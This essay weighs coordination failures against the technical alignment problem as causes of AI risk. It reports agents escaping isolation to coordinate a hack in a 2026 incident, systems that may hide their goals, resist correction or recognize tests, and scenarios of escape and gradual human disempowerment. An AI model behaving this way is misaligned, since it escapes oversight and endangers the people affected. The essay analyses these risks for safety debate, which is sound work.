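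Much of the research on AI governance, meaning how companies and governments should control AI, tries to fix incentives so that competition doesn't lead to a catastrophe. Wilberg argues that researchers should worry equally about the tyranny that might result from trying to prevent one. This smaller point is the most useful part of Wilberg's comparison, and it is good advice whether or not the risks share a root cause.

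### Treaties and shared pastures

If the third attractor depends on agreements to hold back, the historical record is somewhat encouraging, because countries have limited dangerous technologies without first ending rivalry between states or the profit motive. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all production of the main gases that destroy ozone. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

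Schmachtenberger's reply, on The Jim Rutt Show, is that laws need force behind them, and nobody can force a country that has nuclear weapons to give them up. South Africa, however, built six bombs and dismantled them without being forced to. A better reply is that these treaties dealt with easier cases. Ozone-depleting gases had substitutes, and chemical weapons are of limited use against a well-equipped army, while advanced AI could bring enormous wealth and military power. Nintil argued that arms races were easing because the nuclear stockpile was shrinking, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

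Rutt pressed Schmachtenberger on why ordinary regulation would not be enough. He suggested a carbon tax that started at $50 a ton and rose to $200 over 15 years, with a tariff on goods from countries that refused to adopt one. Schmachtenberger called this approach "formally impossible" because companies that stood to lose would pay lobbyists and back rival candidates, and countries such as Brazil or Russia could buy whatever the tariff kept out. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that the policy is impossible. The European Union has charged many of its polluters for carbon emissions since 2005, and in 2026 it extended the charge to some imports.

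Rutt also brought up Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who won a Nobel prize for her work on shared resources. She studied communities that had managed Alpine pastures and Spanish irrigation canals for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. The users made their own rules, watched one another, and punished cheats lightly at first and then more severely. Her examples are awkward for Schmachtenberger, whose answer to Rutt was mostly about the failings of markets and governments, because the villagers relied on neither to manage the land and water they shared.

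He gives a partial answer elsewhere. He told Hagens that cheaters do badly in a group small enough for everyone to know everyone, and that multipolar traps became common when societies outgrew that size. Most of Ostrom's best cases did involve small groups. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so group size may not be the main obstacle. Villagers who overgraze a pasture can see the damage and change the rules before the next summer, but an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors to change the rules.

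The same difficulty limits Nintil's reply to Alexander. Nintil points out that most real dilemmas are repeated, which gives people a reason to cooperate. Even the citizens in Alexander's example, who must give themselves electric shocks, could begin to undo the rule by telling their families over dinner that they hate it. Nintil also finds little evidence that countries compete to weaken pollution controls, but some evidence that they compete to weaken labour rules. This is good evidence against the view that competition always destroys whatever people value. But nobody can punish a cheat after human extinction, so cooperation has to begin with smaller steps that rivals can repeat and check, such as safety tests and warnings about accidents.

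### A few powerful groups

Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) agrees that the risks share a source but names a different one. In an article that CSER quotes, he wrote that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". His book *Goliath's Curse*, which he discussed with Hagens on The Great Simplification (2025), is a history of societies built on domination, which he calls Goliaths. In an interview reprinted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blamed "large, psychopathic corporations and groups" such as big tech, the fossil fuel industry and the military-industrial complex, rather than humanity as a whole.

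Kemp and Schmachtenberger could both be partly right, since Kemp says that these groups are "competing for profit and power". But Kemp also accuses the groups of covering up the risks, which a multipolar trap does not explain. An oil company that hides what it knows about the climate is deceiving people who might otherwise have stopped it. The remedies also differ, because players who are all trapped need an agreement they can trust, whereas if a few groups are imposing risks on everyone else, the public needs the power to inspect and overrule them. In that case, an agreement among the groups might only protect them.

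Two people can find different roots for much the same list of dangers, which is a reason to be wary of both explanations. Nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and AI share many features, including rivalry, secrecy, concentrated wealth and advanced technology, and a theorist could call any of these the root.

### Is there time to change a culture?

People who accept Schmachtenberger's diagnosis may still doubt that it helps with AI. Some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, object that cultures take decades to change and that dangerously capable AI may arrive much sooner. They also doubt that war, pandemics, ecological damage and AI have a single remedy, since a solution to all of them is harder to find than a solution to one.

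Defenders of the metacrisis idea reply that AI may take longer than people expect, that the internet has already made cultures change faster, and that AI itself could speed up the change. The first reply has become much less convincing as AI has improved. The other two are plausible, but a culture that changes quickly can also change for the worse. Schmachtenberger's account also gives reasons to expect that companies would use AI to sell things and win elections before anyone used it to spread wisdom. An agreement to slow AI down would at least allow more time for changing culture, without requiring people to agree first on what is wrong with civilization.

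## Does the thesis neglect the technical problem of alignment?

Slowing AI down would also give engineers more time, but that only helps if they eventually learn to control what they are building. A careful company with no rivals or impatient investors could still lose control of a superintelligent system if it did not know how to give that system the goals it intended.

### A careful developer with no rivals

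Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the strongest version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim applies to any group that builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding, however good its intentions.

They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has acquired. A system with slightly wrong goals might behave well while weak and resist correction once strong. A superintelligence that escaped could also stop anyone from trying again, so the developer would have to succeed the first time.

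Care might not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten parts of the project must all work on the first attempt. A hasty team that gets each part right 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time. A careful team that gets each part right 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time, which is a worthwhile improvement but still means losing control in about 40% of cases.

The formal models of the AI race mostly leave out the technical problem of alignment. In the hypothetical race between two labs, a careful lab added no risk, and in *Racing to the precipice* a team can choose total safety. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose this yet.

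Many people think *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* overstates the danger. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who objects that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic and that the book relies too heavily on a sudden jump in capability. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, and extra time is much more valuable.

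But the objection does not depend on disaster being nearly certain. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that on some days he puts the chance of disaster at 75% and on others at 25%. He said people should be free to take many risks for themselves, but that anything approaching a double-digit chance of disaster is unacceptable for civilization as a whole.

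### What Boeree and Schmachtenberger say about alignment

No well-known critic appears to have accused Boeree or Schmachtenberger by name of neglecting technical alignment. Safety researchers have mostly ignored the metacrisis. Someone asked in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* why the movement did not engage with Schmachtenberger, and one sceptic, who admitted to being uninformed, called the concept "pretty sus". Another forum post, *The root cause*, describes schools of metacrisis thought that would neglect engineering. One school's advice to people who want to solve AI risk is to meditate and learn nonviolent communication instead of building another OpenAI.

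Boeree's case against the AI race depends on alignment being hard. She told Topol that if it were "trivially easy" to align powerful AI with the best of humanity and to avoid accidents, she would want more competition, because everyone would reach the benefits sooner. She also said that nobody knows whether controlling such systems will turn out to be trivial or impossible.

Her condition also requires more than technical alignment. A system that reliably did what its owner wanted would be technically aligned, but it could still help the terrorist she worried about later in the interview. So solving the technical problem would not by itself make her welcome a race.

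Her account of labs skimping on safety checks for fear of their rivals is easier to criticize, because it suggests that labs know how to build AI safely and lack only the time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a team could run every test it had and still not know what goals its system had.

Schmachtenberger, who says he is not an AI expert, describes the danger much as Yudkowsky does. He told Hagens that an autonomous AI with its own goals could put all the atoms on Earth to some other use, and that developers were moving much faster towards building such a system than towards making it safe. He urged listeners to watch an interview in which Yudkowsky said he had worked on the problem for decades and had no solution. Schmachtenberger treats wisdom as necessary but not sufficient for building a safe general AI. He said a group devoted to the thriving of all life could "possibly" build one,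 since it would at least have no perverse incentive.

Schmachtenberger says much less about what else such a group would need. In the same conversation, he and Hagens discussed who owns AI systems, and Schmachtenberger said that an AI's goal is "whatever people code its goal to be". He fears that any list of goals people write down will leave out something that matters, and that a powerful enough system will destroy whatever the list omits. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI gets its goals this way. They fear that nobody can yet reliably get even a bad list into a machine. A wise group would have to solve that problem too, and it would not learn how from meditation, better voting systems or a longer view of history.

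Both recognize that alignment is hard, but they talk as though the main obstacle were the developer's motives or circumstances. This is a real gap in their argument.

### Two problems, four cases

Developers may or may not solve alignment, and they may or may not coordinate. These are the four possible results:

| | Developers race | Developers coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | Each system obeys its owner, and the owners go on competing | Each system obeys its owner, and the owners can agree to limit its use |
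| Alignment unsolved | Somebody probably loses control | They may still lose control if they agree to build carefully, but not if they agree not to build |

Boeree and Yudkowsky would both expect disaster if developers raced to build systems they could not align, and would differ only about whether to stress the race or the unsolved alignment problem. The leaders of AI companies sometimes mention both. According to Bourgon, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that unsolved safety problems might justify a pause, but that it would not help if only his company stopped, because its competitors would race on.

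Even solving both alignment and coordination would leave problems. Greenberg and Bourgon agree that somebody would have to decide what a superintelligence should be used for, and that whoever controlled it might have enormous power over everyone else. A few developers with obedient machines and a firm agreement among themselves could be very hard to remove from power.

The single-developer objection matters most when developers coordinate but do not know how to align their systems. If they agreed to build carefully, with shared tests and longer reviews, as in Boeree's race to the top on safety, they would no longer be rushing, but they still would not know how to do it. How much such an agreement would help depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar judgment about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks the company is great if the technical problems are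 difficult but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder than that, he writes, things look "rather grim for everyone".

An agreement not to build would work, for as long as it held, even if nobody knew how to solve alignment. MIRI has drafted one. The United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that some companies have already passed, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Owners would have to register any linked group of chips as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100s. People could keep using existing models. Bourgon thinks one company stopping alone would do little good, because a less cautious one would take the lead, and he calls this "a big coordination problem". *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the same view and tells any company that feels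 forced to race to beg world leaders to end the race.

So the people who press the technical objection hardest want more coordination than Boeree asked for in her TED talk. They want it to keep developers from building the systems at all until somebody understands them far better than anyone does now, and they don't expect it to make developers build safely.

The difficulty of alignment then determines how long the agreement must last. A fifty-year halt would be much harder for two rival governments to sustain than a five-year one, especially if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs. So even someone who cared only about coordination would be wrong to neglect the technical problem.

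### When obedient machines compete

The best argument for Boeree and Schmachtenberger's view is that things could go badly even if engineers solved alignment. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, describes such a scenario. Companies adopt software to advise their managers, and soon to replace them. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so the others copy them. Machines come to run the mines and factories and trade mainly with one another. Shareholders grow rich but cannot follow what the companies are doing. Eventually people realize that the companies are using up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as drinking water, farmland and oxygen. By then people cannot shut the facilities down, because they are too well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs.

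Critch also told the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and it ended the same way. He calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it leads to the same result whoever carries out each step. Making one company's software safer would not change the ending, since another company would take that company's place.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied that good alignment would largely prevent this. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, he argued, so systems that really served them would not run the companies in a way that killed them. The companies in the story must therefore have compromised on alignment to gain an advantage. He agreed that better cooperation would help with almost any danger, but he rejected the idea that cooperation is itself the problem, because he thought there is always some other problem that people need to cooperate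 to solve.

His reply is persuasive about failures caused by ignorance but less so about those caused by incentives. People in a standing concert crowd already know that they would all rather sit. An honest AI adviser could tell a chief executive that the industry was heading for disaster, but also that stopping alone would ruin his company. To solve that problem, the companies' advisers would have to be good at making and enforcing deals with one another, which is a different skill from obedience. Christiano's point about compromise is stronger. Engineers might know how to align a system only by making it slower or more expensive, and competition would then push companies to use unaligned systems instead. Research that made aligned systems faster or cheaper would help even if nobody learned to coordinate.

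*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument that does not depend on any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, each institution loses a reason to serve people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, much as some oil states do. The effects reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on shaping laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way without any single moment at which to resist. Alexander had predicted something similar for his coffee plantation, but *Gradual Disempowerment* works out the process for whole societies.

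The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost, and cited Christiano's reply to Critch. He worried more about a small group deliberately using AI to take power, which would call for different defences.

Greenblatt's doubt is reasonable for people who own a share of the machines, but most people have little to bargain with except their work and their votes. An aligned assistant could explain to a redundant worker exactly what was happening without giving him any power to change it. This difference between owners and workers also makes gradual disempowerment an awkward example of a multipolar trap. A coordination failure leaves everyone worse off, whereas an owner who no longer needs his workers may be better off than before, at least for a while. What Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore only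 partly a trap, since some of it is people gaining at the expense of others.

### Haste or ignorance?

Events in 2026 have not clearly shown which problem matters more. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

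Boeree could blame the hack on haste, since a company under less pressure might have tested the barriers between its agents more thoroughly. Yudkowsky could argue that the company had to rely on barriers only because it didn't know how to give agents the right goals. They could both be right, because either better barriers or better-behaved agents might have prevented the hack, but even a company with no competitors could have made the same two mistakes.

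METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims gives more support to the technical objection. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

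Some of these weaknesses seem to come from ignorance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. More time alone would not fix either. But Jurkovic and colleagues suspected, from examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Haste is a more likely explanation for that weakness, because companies know much more about how to monitor a system than about how to read its goals.

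We also can't count on the models staying too weak to do much harm. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The same ability could speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude agents to work on ten known faults in small models, such as deceiving people under pressure and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. An agent proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models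 up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned to a single test did not carry over to new tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. But the agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

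Safety work on measurable faults may therefore be getting cheap enough that a company has little to gain by skipping it. That would weaken the trap Boeree describes, even without any agreement between companies. It would not help much with the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, that nobody can measure what a system wants. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed.

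*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing the harder parts of alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken arguments that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. Agents trained in the same way on the same data will tend to make the same mistakes, so a large body of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. A company in a race would be tempted to accept such an argument without checking it closely. Without rivals, it could spend years checking, but it would still need some way to recognize the mistake.
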